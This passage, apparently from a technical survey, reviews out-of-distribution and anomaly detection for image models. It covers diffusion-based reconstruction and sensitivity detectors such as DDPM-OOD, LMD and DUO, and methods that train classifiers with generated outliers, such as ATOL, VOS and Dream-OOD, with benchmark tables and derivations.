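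Better pretrained features improve detection a great deal. In *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the features of a large pretrained vision transformer and randomly switch off parts of the bottleneck during training. A single model for all product types reached 99.9% on MVTec-AD and 99.3% on VisA, better than the best earlier detectors trained on one type at a time. Even with only eight normal images per type, it reached 98.7% and 97.4%. Detection also improved with a larger model, higher resolution and better pretraining. On these benchmarks, therefore, having few examples of each product is not a serious obstacle if the network has already learned from a very large collection, as with the masked pretraining described earlier.

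Detection remains difficult on more diverse collections. Guo and colleagues' model scored 92.1% on Real-IAD, an earlier dataset with 30 object types. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) argues that noise-based remedies, such as those in UniAD and the first Dinomaly, have limited effect on complex medical and industrial data.

The usual way of testing these detectors can also hide part of the problem. *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment* (2024) points out that researchers usually train one model on all types but test each type separately. Suppose normal screws score 1 and 2 and damaged ones 3 and 4, while normal carpets score 5 and 6 and damaged ones 7 and 8. The AUROC is 100% for each type but falls to 75% when the types are mixed, because normal carpets score higher than damaged screws. The paper reports noticeable drops when existing detectors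 are tested on mixed types. Guo and colleagues also test their detector with a single threshold for all types, which is closer to how a detector for unsorted inputs would work.

### Harder tests and more classes

Comparisons between datasets often change the difficulty of the test along with the diversity of the ID data. You et al. tested UniAD on several splits of CIFAR-10, each with five normal classes and five outlier classes, and its AUROC ranged from 80.9% to 93.0%. In the hardest split, dogs and trucks were normal, while cats and automobiles were outliers. In the easiest, all four of these classes were outliers. Since the number of normal classes was constant, the 12-point difference probably comes mostly from which similar classes were divided between normal and outlier.

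This confounding affects the usual near-OOD tests, such as CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. But diversity itself causes some of the extra difficulty, because an outlier is more likely to resemble something in the ID data when the data include more kinds of things.

Detection also gets worse as the number of classes grows when it uses a classifier and no generator. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) trained classifiers on between 50 and 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested each on the same four OOD datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the MSP baseline wrongly accepted 17% of outliers with 50 classes and 77% with 1,000. Neither missing modes nor a change in the outliers can explain this increase.

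Huang and Li also separated diversity from scarcity. With plants from iNaturalist as the outliers, they increased the number of classes from 50 to 1,000 in two ways:

| Training images | Increase in outliers wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| 700 per class | 42 points |
| 35,000 in total, so 35 per class at the end | 57 points |

Greater diversity alone therefore caused most of the decline in detection, and having fewer images per class added about 14 points. The number of images might matter more for a network trained from scratch. In their main experiments, Huang and Li took a network already trained on all of ImageNet and retrained only its last layer. If they did the same here, the network learned its features from far more than 35,000 images.

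The choice of score also matters. Huang and Li's own method, MOS, divides the 1,000 classes into eight broad groups, such as animals and plants, and gives each group an extra "others" output. Photographs of animals then serve as outliers for the plant group, so the method needs no generator and no images from outside the ID data. MOS treats an input as OOD if every group assigns it to "others". Averaged over the four datasets, it wrongly accepted 40% of outliers, compared with 77% for MSP, with almost the same classification accuracy. As the number of classes grew from 50 to 1,000 with 700 images each, its error on the iNaturalist plants rose by only 5 points. Its error on photographs of places rose by 39 points when the total number of images was fixed instead of the number per class.

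More labels aren't harmful in themselves. In *Sub-clusters of Normal Data for Anomaly Detection*, Lee and Lee (2020) trained classifiers on photographs of cars and used other vehicles as outliers. On the same photographs, the AUROC of MSP was 58% when the cars were divided into two groups and 71% when all ten types were labelled separately. Finer labels seem to help when they describe variety that is already in the data.

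Greater diversity in the ID data doesn't always hurt generative detectors more than classifier-based ones. In the earlier results with SVHN house numbers as the outliers, changing the ID data from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 lowered the AUROC of the classifier-based MSP by 20 points, but that of the diffusion detector DDPM-OOD by only 7.

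## Do diffusion models make reconstruction reliable?

Diffusion models don't require choosing a code size in advance, a requirement that makes autoencoders hard to tune. But they don't guarantee that outliers get larger reconstruction errors than in-distribution data. Even an ideal denoiser can reproduce some outliers more accurately, so recent detectors add other measurements from the same model or drop reconstruction.

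### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

A diffusion detector adds noise to the test image, uses the model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. The noise destroys part of the image, and the model has to replace that part using what it learned from ID data. The model can copy almost any input when there is very little noise, but at full noise nothing of the input survives and the model generates a new image. The noise level therefore controls how much of the input the model can use, as code size does in an autoencoder, but a builder can change the noise level without retraining the model.

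Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, used this idea to build DDPM-OOD:

1. Train a diffusion model with 1,000 noise steps on ID images.
2. Add noise to the test image at 100 different levels, from step 10 to step 1,000, and denoise each noisy copy.
3. Compare each reconstruction with the original using the squared pixel error and LPIPS, a distance between the features that a pretrained image network computes for the two images.
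4. Convert the 200 differences to Z-scores using held-out ID images, and average them.

The Z-scores are necessary because errors grow with the noise. If ID images have an average error of 0.10 at one noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.02, then an error of 0.16 at that level has a Z-score of 3.

With a model trained on SVHN house numbers, reconstructions of in-distribution images still resembled the originals after noising to step 500 or 600. Reconstructions of outliers began to look different from the originals at about step 100. Beyond step 700, the outputs looked like new samples whatever the input was.

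In Graham and colleagues' results, the choice of distance seems to matter at least as much as the range of noise levels, which they present as the main advance. The table gives AUROC for DDPM-OOD with each distance. CelebA is a dataset of face photographs.

| ID data | OOD data | Pixel error | LPIPS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 40.2% | 98.5% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 70.3% | 50.5% | 68.5% |
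| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 upside down | 57.2% | 58.6% | 63.2% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 77.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.7% | 87.5% | 99.6% |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a simpler detector using only pixel error and one noise level scored 37.8%. Using 100 noise levels raised this only to 40.2%, and nearly all the remaining improvement came from LPIPS. Much of the performance therefore comes from pretrained features, as with SR-OOD. However, LPIPS did no better than chance on faces.

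DDPM-OOD was more consistent on medical images. Graham and colleagues trained it on one kind of scan at a time, such as chest X-rays, and used the other five kinds as outliers. Its lowest AUROC was 99.3%, compared with 89.5% for an autoencoder. Each kind of scan is much less varied than CIFAR-10, and a head scan is plainly different from a hand X-ray.

### Filling in a checkerboard

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, hide parts of the image and have a diffusion model fill them in. Their method, LMD ("Lift, Map, Detect"), divides the image into an 8×8 grid and hides half the patches in a checkerboard pattern, switching to the other half on the next attempt. The hidden patches start as noise. At every denoising step, LMD puts back a copy of the visible patches with the amount of noise for that step, so the model has to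 fill the gaps to match them. The score is the median LPIPS distance between the original image and ten reconstructions.

The hidden patches need to be small. When Liu and colleagues hid one large central square instead, the AUROC with handwritten digits as ID and Japanese characters as OOD fell below 50%, because the model had too little of the image left to rebuild even the digits correctly. The choice between hiding patches and adding noise mattered less. Adding noise up to step 500 instead of hiding patches lowered the AUROC from 99.2% to 97.6% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 60.7% to 60.0% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

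LMD averaged 90.7% over 12 pairs of datasets, compared with 65.1% for an autoencoder. But it scored only 56.8% with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, and the autoencoder did better when SVHN was the ID dataset. LMD also depends heavily on LPIPS. Replacing LPIPS with pixel error lowers its score on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 99.2% to 15.5%.

Another set of pretrained features, from the SimCLRv2 network, raised LMD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 60.7% to 71.3%. However, a detector that measured the Mahalanobis distance between pretrained features, without a diffusion model, scored 80.6% on the same pair. Detection of near-OOD images therefore seems to depend mostly on the features, and reconstruction may even make it worse.

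### Why an ideal denoiser can favour outliers

Javid and colleagues, who introduced the detector DUO, prove that the pixel-error failures would remain even if the networks were trained perfectly.

Suppose that ID data follow a distribution $p$ and outliers follow $q$. The ideal ID denoiser $D_p$ takes a noisy input and returns the average of all the clean ID inputs that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. No other denoiser has a lower average squared error on ID data. Let $D_q$ be the ideal denoiser for the outliers. The detector doesn't have $D_q$, but it is useful for the analysis. For an outlier $x$, the detector's error can be split in two:

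$$x - D_p = (x - D_q) + (D_q - D_p)$$

Squaring this gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because $D_q$ is the average of the outliers that could have produced the noisy input. Subtracting the average error on ID data then gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\lVert x - D_p\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\lVert x - D_p\rVert^2}_{\text{OOD error minus ID error}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\lVert x - D_q\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\lVert x - D_p\rVert^2}_{\text{difference in how hard they are to denoise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\lVert D_q - D_p\rVert^2}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

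The mismatch term, which is the one a detector should measure, can't be negative. The other term is the difference in error between outliers and in-distribution data when each is denoised by its own ideal denoiser, and it is negative when the outliers are easier to denoise. If it is negative enough to outweigh the mismatch term, outliers have a lower average error than in-distribution data, and the detector ranks them as more normal.

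For example, suppose that ID data are equally likely to be −1 or 1 and that the only outlier is 0. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the ideal ID denoiser for a noisy value $y$ is

$$D_p(y) = \tanh(y/\sigma^2)$$

This is close to −1 or 1 when the noisy value clearly points to one of them, and close to 0 when it could have come from either. The average squared errors are:

| Noise $\sigma$ | ID error | Outlier error |
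|---|---|---|
| 3 (heavy) | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 (light) | 0.001 | 0.77 |

Under heavy noise, the denoiser can't distinguish −1 from 1, so it outputs a value near 0, which reconstructs the ID data poorly and the outlier very well. Under light noise, it can distinguish the ID values and reproduces each almost exactly, but it usually moves the outlier most of the way to −1 or 1.

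The formula explains the change. A denoiser made for the outlier would always output 0, with no error. At $\sigma = 3$, the first term is therefore 0 − 0.90, and adding the mismatch of 0.09 gives −0.81. At $\sigma = 0.3$, the first term is almost zero, so the mismatch of 0.77 determines the order.

Light noise doesn't always help. Suppose ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, and outliers follow one with mean 0 and variance 1. The ideal denoiser shrinks every noisy value towards 0, which adds more error for values far from 0. The outliers then have a lower average error at every noise level, so changing the noise level can't fix the detector.

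CIFAR-trained models probably fail on the house numbers in SVHN in much the same way, because those images are simpler. Javid and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model on SVHN to estimate both terms. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID, the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage SVHN gets from being easier to denoise. The two estimated terms together came within 8.3% of the observed difference in error, which supports the explanation well. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) had already reported that an image's complexity strongly affects a diffusion model's likelihood estimate at low noise levels.

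The result contradicts *EigenScore*, an earlier paper also co-written by Shirin Shoushtari, which states that an ID denoiser's error is larger on OOD inputs on average. The proof in *EigenScore* supports the conclusion that the ID denoiser $D_p$ does no better on outliers than $D_q$, a denoiser made for them, but it does not compare $D_p$'s error on outliers with its error on ID data. At $\sigma = 3$ in the example, $D_p$ has an error of 0.09 on the outlier, which is worse than $D_q$'s error of 0 but far better than $D_p$'s error of 0.90 on ID data.

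### Measuring the denoiser's uncertainty

EigenScore itself doesn't use reconstruction error, so the mistake doesn't necessarily affect the detector. It measures how uncertain the model is about the clean image. For an ideal denoiser and a noisy input $y$, the covariance of the possible clean images is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid y] = \sigma^2 \, \frac{\partial D_p(y)}{\partial y}$$

A detector can therefore estimate the uncertainty by perturbing the noisy image slightly and measuring how much the output changes. In the example with ID data at −1 and 1, the slope of the denoiser at $y = 0$ is $1/\sigma^2$, so the variance is 1, which is correct because the model assigns equal probability to −1 and 1 there.

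The average variance at $\sigma = 3$ is 0.90 for ID data and 0.91 for the outlier. At $\sigma = 1$ it is 0.45 and 0.61, and at $\sigma = 0.3$ it is 0.001 and 0.23. The outlier has the higher variance at all three noise levels, even where it has the lower reconstruction error, though the difference almost disappears under heavy noise. Javid and colleagues prove the same ordering for ID data on two parallel flat surfaces with the outliers halfway between them.

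The denoiser's uncertainty doesn't help detect outliers for every distribution. If the ID data follow a single normal distribution, the ideal denoiser is linear and its uncertainty is the same for every input, so it can't separate ID data from outliers. Uncertainty is most useful for outliers that lie between kinds of ID data, where autoencoders often fail.

EigenScore estimates the directions in which the clean images that could underlie a noisy image differ most. It starts with a few trial directions, shifts the noisy image slightly forward and backward along each, and uses the resulting changes in the network's output as the next directions. After a few rounds, it adds up the largest variances (the leading eigenvalues of the covariance). It repeats this at several noise levels and sums the Z-scores. This method avoids computing the full matrix of derivatives but still takes thousands of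 passes through the network.

DUO combines the pixel reconstruction error with a cheaper measure of sensitivity. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and records how the features in one of the decoder's intermediate layers change. Javid and colleagues measure features there because later layers can weaken or cancel the response before it reaches the output. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three leading eigenvalues of these changes, and the final score is

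$$S = \gamma z_R + (1 - \gamma) z_J$$

where $z_R$ and $z_J$ are the standardised reconstruction and sensitivity scores.

DUO chooses the layer and the weight $\gamma$ using rotated and upside-down ID images as stand-ins for outliers. It picks the layer that best separates them from the originals. For the sensitivity score, it uses the three noise levels at which ID images vary least. The resulting weight on reconstruction is 0.21 for CIFAR-10 and 0.51 for CelebA. This presumably works less well for images with no natural orientation, such as microscope slides or textures, because a rotated copy would look normal.

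The two scores do complement each other. The table gives AUROC for each one alone and for the combination:

| ID data | OOD data | Reconstruction | Sensitivity | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 14.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 12.2% | 89.9% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 69.7% | 50.1% | 54.4% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 86.1% | 99.5% |
| Average of 12 pairs | | 70.4% | 85.6% | 89.7% |

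Combining sensitivity and reconstruction doesn't always help. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, DUO was worse than sensitivity alone at detecting house numbers and worse than reconstruction alone at detecting faces. Without outliers to test on, a user couldn't know which score to trust.

When Javid and colleagues used some real outliers to choose the layer and noise levels, the average rose to 92.0%. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100 against faces, from 54.4% to 76.9%, but the outliers they used to choose these settings were also faces from CelebA.

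### Checking for symmetry

*GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model treats a flipped or rotated image consistently. The model's output at each noise level can be read as the direction of a small change that would make the noisy image more probable. GEPC flips, rotates or shifts the noisy image, computes this direction, and undoes the transformation on the result. If the model has learned that left-facing and right-facing dogs are equally common, the direction computed from a flipped dog image should then match the one for the original. The OOD score is the squared difference between the two directions, averaged over transformations and noise levels.

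Rouzoumka and colleagues use normal distributions to show why this can reveal a shift in the mean that the length of the direction doesn't. Moving the mean of a distribution away from zero leaves the average length unchanged. But if the transformation is a change of sign, the average squared difference becomes $2\lVert\mu\rVert^2/\sigma^4$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma^2$ the variance, so it grows with the shift.

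That example compares the exact directions for two distributions, but a detector has only one model, trained on ID data. If the ID data are perfectly symmetric, an ideal model is symmetric at every input, including outliers. In the example with ID data at −1 and 1, $\tanh(-y/\sigma^2) = -\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$ for every $y$, so the GEPC score is zero everywhere. For symmetric data, GEPC can work only because a real network becomes inconsistent on inputs unlike those it trained on. Rouzoumka and colleagues expect this, since training constrains the network very little on such inputs. A better model could therefore make the detector worse, just as a perfect GAN generator would make the discriminator a worse detector.

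### Accuracy and running time

Javid and colleagues compared these detectors on 12 dataset pairs drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. They also tested most of the detectors with 64×64-pixel ImageNet photographs as ID data. DiffPath, included in the table for comparison, measures the shape of the path by which a diffusion model turns an image into noise. The times are for one image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor.

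| Detector | Average of 12 pairs | Lowest of 12 | ImageNet against SVHN | ImageNet against textures | Network passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 77.1% | 56.9% | 90.1% | 48.6% | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| DiffPath | 78.4% | 32.8% | 75.3% | 69.9% | 10 | 0.29 |
| GEPC | 78.4% | 42.7% | – | – | 16 | 0.15 |
| DDPM-OOD | 81.7% | 46.2% | 20.8% | 57.0% | 350 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 83.8% | 42.7% | 75.5% | 70.9% | 7,000 | 9.48 |
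| DUO | 89.7% | 54.4% | 95.2% | 81.3% | 197 | 0.28 |

DUO has the best average by almost six points, but every detector has at least one pair on which it is close to chance or worse. For LMD, GEPC and DDPM-OOD, that pair is CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. For EigenScore and DUO it is CIFAR-100 against faces. (CIFAR-100 has five classes of people, so faces are not completely foreign to it.)

DDPM-OOD shows how badly reconstruction can fail on diverse data. With SVHN as the outliers, it does well when the ID data are CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but its AUROC is only 20.8% when they are ImageNet. A model trained on a thousand kinds of object evidently reconstructs house numbers very well, even as measured by LPIPS. ImageNet's larger image size may also contribute, because enlarging a 32×32 house number makes it smoother and easier to denoise. Large images did not prevent DUO from scoring 99.9% on less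 varied ID data, with 256×256 photographs of human faces as ID and animal faces as OOD.

High scores on some near-OOD pairs may reflect how the images were processed rather than their content. DiffPath separated Tiny ImageNet from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 99.3% and from CIFAR-100 with 99.5%, but scored 55.4% and 47.5% when the two CIFAR datasets were tested against each other. Tiny ImageNet's images had to be shrunk to CIFAR's size, and DiffPath may have detected traces of the resizing.

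Javid and colleagues also tried DUO on recorded movements of simulated robots. It detected random movements almost perfectly. But the AUROC was between 51% and 58% when the outliers came from a half-trained robot and the ID data were a mixture of recordings from throughout a robot's training. The mixture already contained movements similar to the outliers.

For many uses, running time matters as much as accuracy. At 191 seconds per image, LMD would take about 22 days to check 10,000 images one at a time, while DUO would take 47 minutes. DUO uses 197 passes per image, 192 for sensitivity (32 directions, two nudges each, at three noise levels) and five for reconstruction. These passes don't depend on each other, so the processor can run them together. This is why DUO takes no longer than DiffPath, which runs ten passes in sequence.

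DDPM-OOD was originally much slower. Reconstructing from 100 noise levels takes 50,500 passes with the standard sampler and 5,050 with a faster one. Graham and colleagues found that using only 13 noise levels reduced the number of passes to 637 and lowered the AUROC by just 1.5 points on average. They suggest that the method suits self-driving cars less well than medical imaging, where a warning within minutes may be soon enough. Even DUO is far slower than DisCoPatch, the GAN-based detector that takes 1.6 milliseconds.

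### How much depends on the underlying model?

Published results for a single detector vary a lot. LMD scored 99.2% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN in its own paper and 82.1% in the comparison by Javid and colleagues. Some of the difference could come from the diffusion model, since two research groups rarely use the same one.

Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, tested several detectors on the same diffusion models. They used two designs, "improved diffusion" and the newer EDM, and trained each on either CIFAR-10 or CelebA. In their 12 dataset pairs, the in-distribution data is CIFAR-10, SVHN or CelebA, and the outliers include CIFAR-100 and textures. CFS is their own detector, and MSMA is an older method that uses the size of the model's correction at ten noise levels. The table gives average AUROC.

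| Detector | CIFAR-10, improved diffusion | CIFAR-10, EDM | CelebA, improved diffusion | CelebA, EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 55.0% | 55.9% | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| GEPC | 61.6% | 77.4% | 74.9% | 74.5% |
| DiffPath | 77.8% | 79.2% | 82.9% | 77.6% |
| MSMA | 79.2% | 79.6% | 88.1% | 79.0% |
| CFS | 88.7% | 91.6% | 90.8% | 92.8% |

Changing only the model's design changed GEPC's score by 16 points in one case and by less than half a point in another. MSMA scored nine points higher with the older design. The 16-point and nine-point differences are larger than DUO's six-point lead over EigenScore, so a comparison that also changes the model can easily rank detectors wrongly. DUO's lead is probably more reliable than most, because Javid and colleagues used EigenScore's datasets and models where possible. Their DiffPath results are less comparable, since they came from a single model trained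 on faces.

DDPM-OOD scores low for a different reason. It assumes that the model has learned the ID data, but these tests use the same model for every ID dataset, so it often hasn't. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 has to reconstruct house numbers as the "normal" data. The results show that DDPM-OOD does poorly with a model trained on other data, but not how well it works with one trained on the ID data.

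CFS doesn't reconstruct anything. It adds a little noise to the image, runs the network once, and takes the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel in two internal layers. The score is the average squared Z-score of these numbers relative to in-distribution training images. Using one layer was almost as good, averaging 88.6% on the first model in the table. Rouzoumka and colleagues did not include EigenScore or DUO in their main comparison, so we can't tell from it whether DUO's extra passes would be worthwhile on a shared model.

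CFS is more practical than DUO when ID data are limited, since it needs only enough images to estimate some averages. DUO needs a diffusion model trained on the ID data, which Javid and colleagues list as a limitation when data are scarce or training is too expensive.

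## Do newer generators make better training outliers?

A better generator can make worse training outliers because its accurate copies of ID images are labelled as outliers during training. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this "mistaken OOD generation" in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*. Some newer methods change what the classifier learns from generated images. Others generate internal features instead of images, or steer a diffusion model away from the ID data.

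### The cost of accurate copies

Lee and colleagues' confidence loss makes the damage easy to calculate. Suppose that an image $x$ clearly belongs to one of $K$ classes, and that its density is $p(x)$ in the ID data and $p_g(x)$ among the generated outliers. The classifier that minimises the loss gives the correct class the probability

$$\frac{p(x) + \beta\, p_g(x)/K}{p(x) + \beta\, p_g(x)}$$

This probability is 100% if the generator never produces anything like $x$. If the generator copies the ID data perfectly, $p_g(x) = p(x)$, and with ten classes and $\beta = 1$ it falls to 1.1/2 = 55%. The classifier then loses nearly half its confidence on every ID image and never trains on anything outside the ID data.

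Zheng and colleagues measured a milder version of the problem by mixing ID images into a set of real outliers. With CIFAR-100 as ID, they set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images and counted the outliers that the detector also accepted. This miss rate was 35.7% with clean outliers and 64.2% when three quarters of the "outliers" were really ID images. (The miss rates below all use this threshold. The papers call them FPR95, with the roles of ID and OOD swapped.)

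Lee and colleagues add a loss term to keep the generator away from the ID classes. Zheng and colleagues argue that no such rule is fully reliable, because a generator trained only on ID data has no information about outliers.

### ATOL's artificial task

Zheng and colleagues designed their method, ATOL, to work even if some generated outliers look like ID images. It gives the classifier a second, artificial detection task:

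1. Set up one Gaussian distribution per class in the space of the generator's input codes. Codes from the dense parts of these Gaussians will produce artificial ID images, and codes drawn evenly from the rest of the space will produce artificial outliers.
2. Adjust the generator so that codes far apart produce images far apart. Otherwise, codes from the two regions could lead to the same image.
3. Train the classifier to label both real and artificial ID images, and to spread its probability evenly over the classes for artificial outliers.
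4. During this training, pull the features of each artificial ID image towards those of real images with the same label.

The images from the "horse" Gaussian only need to land in the same part of the classifier's feature space as real horses, even if they don't look like horses. The classifier has learned to keep the artificial outliers away from that part of the space, so the outliers should be away from the real horses too.

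Zheng and colleagues prove this by assuming that the classifier separates the artificial groups almost perfectly and that the real and artificial ID features match. These assumptions can't both hold if an artificial outlier is an exact copy of a real ID image, because identical images have identical features. ATOL therefore tolerates outliers that resemble ID images, but not exact copies.

The table gives AUROC averaged over several OOD datasets. Zheng and colleagues reran the earlier methods with the same generator as ATOL.

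| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.1% | 76.5% | 74.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | 86.5% | 75.8% | 66.8% |
| Sricharan and Srivastava | 93.0% | 77.7% | 77.0% |
| Vernekar and colleagues | 94.1% | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| ATOL | 97.1% | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 97.0% | 90.3% | 78.9% |

ATOL improved a lot on the earlier GAN methods, and on CIFAR-10 it matched outlier exposure, which trains with real outliers. Its lead over outlier exposure on ImageNet is less convincing. Zheng and colleagues attribute the weak result for outlier exposure to overlap between the real outliers and the ID classes, so a cleaner set might have done better. CSI, which learns features by comparing distorted copies of images, had a higher AUROC than ATOL on ImageNet (91.2%), although it missed more outliers at the chosen threshold.

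On the near-OOD pair of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ATOL reached 91.2%, about two points below the earlier result for outlier exposure, which used a different network. ATOL does not train on real outliers, but Zheng and colleagues chose its settings by how well it detected outliers in validation datasets.

Keeping the two regions of codes apart is essential. When Zheng and colleagues let them overlap, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell to 51.3%, about the same as guessing. Removing the generator adjustment instead lowered it to 74.0%, and removing feature matching lowered it to 80.6%.

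### Does variety matter more than realism?

Zheng and colleagues also ran ATOL with different generators, including a DCGAN with random weights that had learned nothing from any image.

| Generator | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN with random weights | 95.6% | 83.3% |
| DCGAN | 97.1% | 86.2% |
| StyleGAN2 | 96.6% | 89.2% |
| BigGAN | 97.9% | 91.3% |

Even the random network beat every earlier GAN method in the comparison, so training outliers evidently don't have to look realistic. Better generators did help, especially on CIFAR-100, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the variety of the generated images is closely related to detection. But they did not measure variety, and StyleGAN2 and BigGAN also make more realistic images than DCGAN, so realism could also explain the improvement. Using 256 artificial outliers in each training step instead of 64 also lowered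 the miss rate on CIFAR-100, from 63.3% to 55.0%.

The results on individual datasets complicate the explanation. Two of the OOD datasets contain LSUN scenes, shrunk to CIFAR's size in one and cropped to it in the other. With CIFAR-100 as ID, replacing DCGAN with BigGAN cut the miss rate on the shrunken scenes from 55.4% to 7.8% but raised it on the cropped scenes from 10.1% to 44.0%. If BigGAN had simply covered more kinds of outlier, both miss rates should have fallen. The classifier may partly be learning traces of how images were processed, which would differ between generators.

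### Outliers made from features

A classifier such as ResNet-34 reduces a 224×224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 numbers, to a vector of 512 features before it computes the class scores. Making outliers as feature vectors is much easier than generating them as images, because there are far fewer dimensions to cover and no generator has to produce convincing fur or leaves. But nobody can check these outliers by looking at them, and training on them can't make the classifier detect anything that its features leave out.

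OpenGAN trains a GAN on such features. The generator produces fake feature vectors, the discriminator learns to tell them from the vectors of real ID images, and the discriminator's output becomes the score. This output becomes less informative as the generator improves, so the method depends heavily on when training stops. OpenGAN uses real outliers to choose which saved discriminator to keep, but this approach worked badly in the common benchmark. One version also trains on real outliers.

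VOS needs no GAN. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, draws many vectors, and keeps the least likely ones as outliers. If a class had a single feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the least likely of 1,000 draws would usually be between 3 and 4 units from the mean. VOS then trains the classifier to separate these vectors from real ones by their energy,

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

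where $f_k(x)$ is the score for class $k$. Two class scores of 5 and 0 give an energy of about −5.0, while two scores of 0 give −0.7, so an input that matches no class has a higher energy.

In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues reject the assumption that features follow a Gaussian distribution. They trained digit classifiers with only two or three units in the last hidden layer so they could plot the features, and found that the features lay in a few narrow regions. This is weak evidence about layers with hundreds of units, but a Gaussian isn't guaranteed to fit those either.

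Their method, BAL, leaves a trained classifier unchanged and trains a GAN on its features. The discriminator receives a feature vector together with a class label. It learns to reject the generator's output, real vectors paired with the wrong label, and random vectors from the box that contains the ID features. Most of the random vectors are easy to reject because the ID features fill little of the box. To make harder ones, BAL takes a generated vector close to the ID data and moves it in the direction that lowers the discriminator's output. The final score multiplies the classifier's top probability by the discriminator's output.

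BAL's discriminator also trains on examples from the rest of the feature space, so it should degrade less than an ordinary discriminator if the generator becomes very accurate. Pei and colleagues report that BAL, without training on real outliers, lowers FPR95 by up to 13.9% compared with earlier methods.

### Dream-OOD

Diffusion models made it practical to draw varied, high-resolution outliers that people can inspect. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, use Stable Diffusion, a public model that draws images from text descriptions. They argue that it is nearly impossible to describe an unknown outlier in words, so their method, Dream-OOD, alters the numerical code that Stable Diffusion normally computes from a class name:

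1. Train an image encoder on the ID data so that the vector for each photograph lies close to Stable Diffusion's code for its class name.
2. Find photographs whose vectors are unusually far from their neighbours, which suggests that they lie near the edge of the ID data. Add random noise to these vectors several times, and keep the result furthest from the ID data.
3. Give this vector to Stable Diffusion in place of the class name's code.
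4. Train a classifier with the resulting images as outliers, using the same energy-based loss as VOS.

Du and colleagues tested Dream-OOD on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with plants, two collections of scenes, and textures as OOD data. They generated 1,000 outliers per class and compared it with simpler ways of choosing what Stable Diffusion generates.

| Training outliers | AUROC |
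|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 89.5% |
| Class-name codes with random noise | 89.9% |
| Class-name codes with noise trained to avoid the ID features | 91.5% |
| Codes halfway between two class names | 90.8% |
| Names of the other 900 ImageNet classes | 87.8% |
| Dream-OOD | 92.0% |

Codes halfway between two class names often produced ordinary ID images, another case of mistaken OOD generation. Too much noise in Dream-OOD itself had the opposite effect, making the images so unlike the ID data that they no longer helped the classifier learn a tight boundary.

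### GOOD

*GOOD* changes the image, not the text, while Stable Diffusion is generating it. The prompt asks for an ordinary picture of an ID class, such as a hen. At each denoising step, GOOD runs an existing classifier on the model's current estimate of the finished picture and uses the classifier's gradient to make small changes that make the picture look more out-of-distribution.

It measures foreignness in two ways. One is the energy, which is high for images that are unlikely under the classifier. Using it tends to give abstract pictures with odd colours and materials. The other is the distance to the $k$-th nearest ID image in the classifier's feature space. Using this distance gives more realistic pictures with unusual details, such as distorted fur or an unfamiliar pose.

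Changes that are too small produce an ordinary hen labelled as an outlier, and changes that are too large produce an outlier that is too easy to be useful. The paper therefore mixes many step sizes instead of looking for the best one. It uses 23,000 images, each of which takes about 5.7 times as long to generate as an unguided one. The total generation time is equivalent to about 131,000 unguided images, compared with the 100,000 images in Dream-OOD.

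The table compares methods on ImageNet-100 with a ResNet-34 classifier. ReAct caps an ordinary classifier's internal activations and does not train on outliers. NPOS makes outliers from features. NCIS, a successor to Dream-OOD, learns a more flexible model of the codes.

| Method | AUROC | Miss rate | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 89.5% | 48.7% | 87.6% |
| ReAct | 91.6% | 41.2% | 87.6% |
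| Lee and colleagues' GAN | 67.0% | 85.4% | 79.5% |
| VOS | 90.0% | 49.0% | 87.5% |
| NPOS | 89.0% | 44.0% | 85.4% |
| Dream-OOD | 92.0% | 38.8% | 87.5% |
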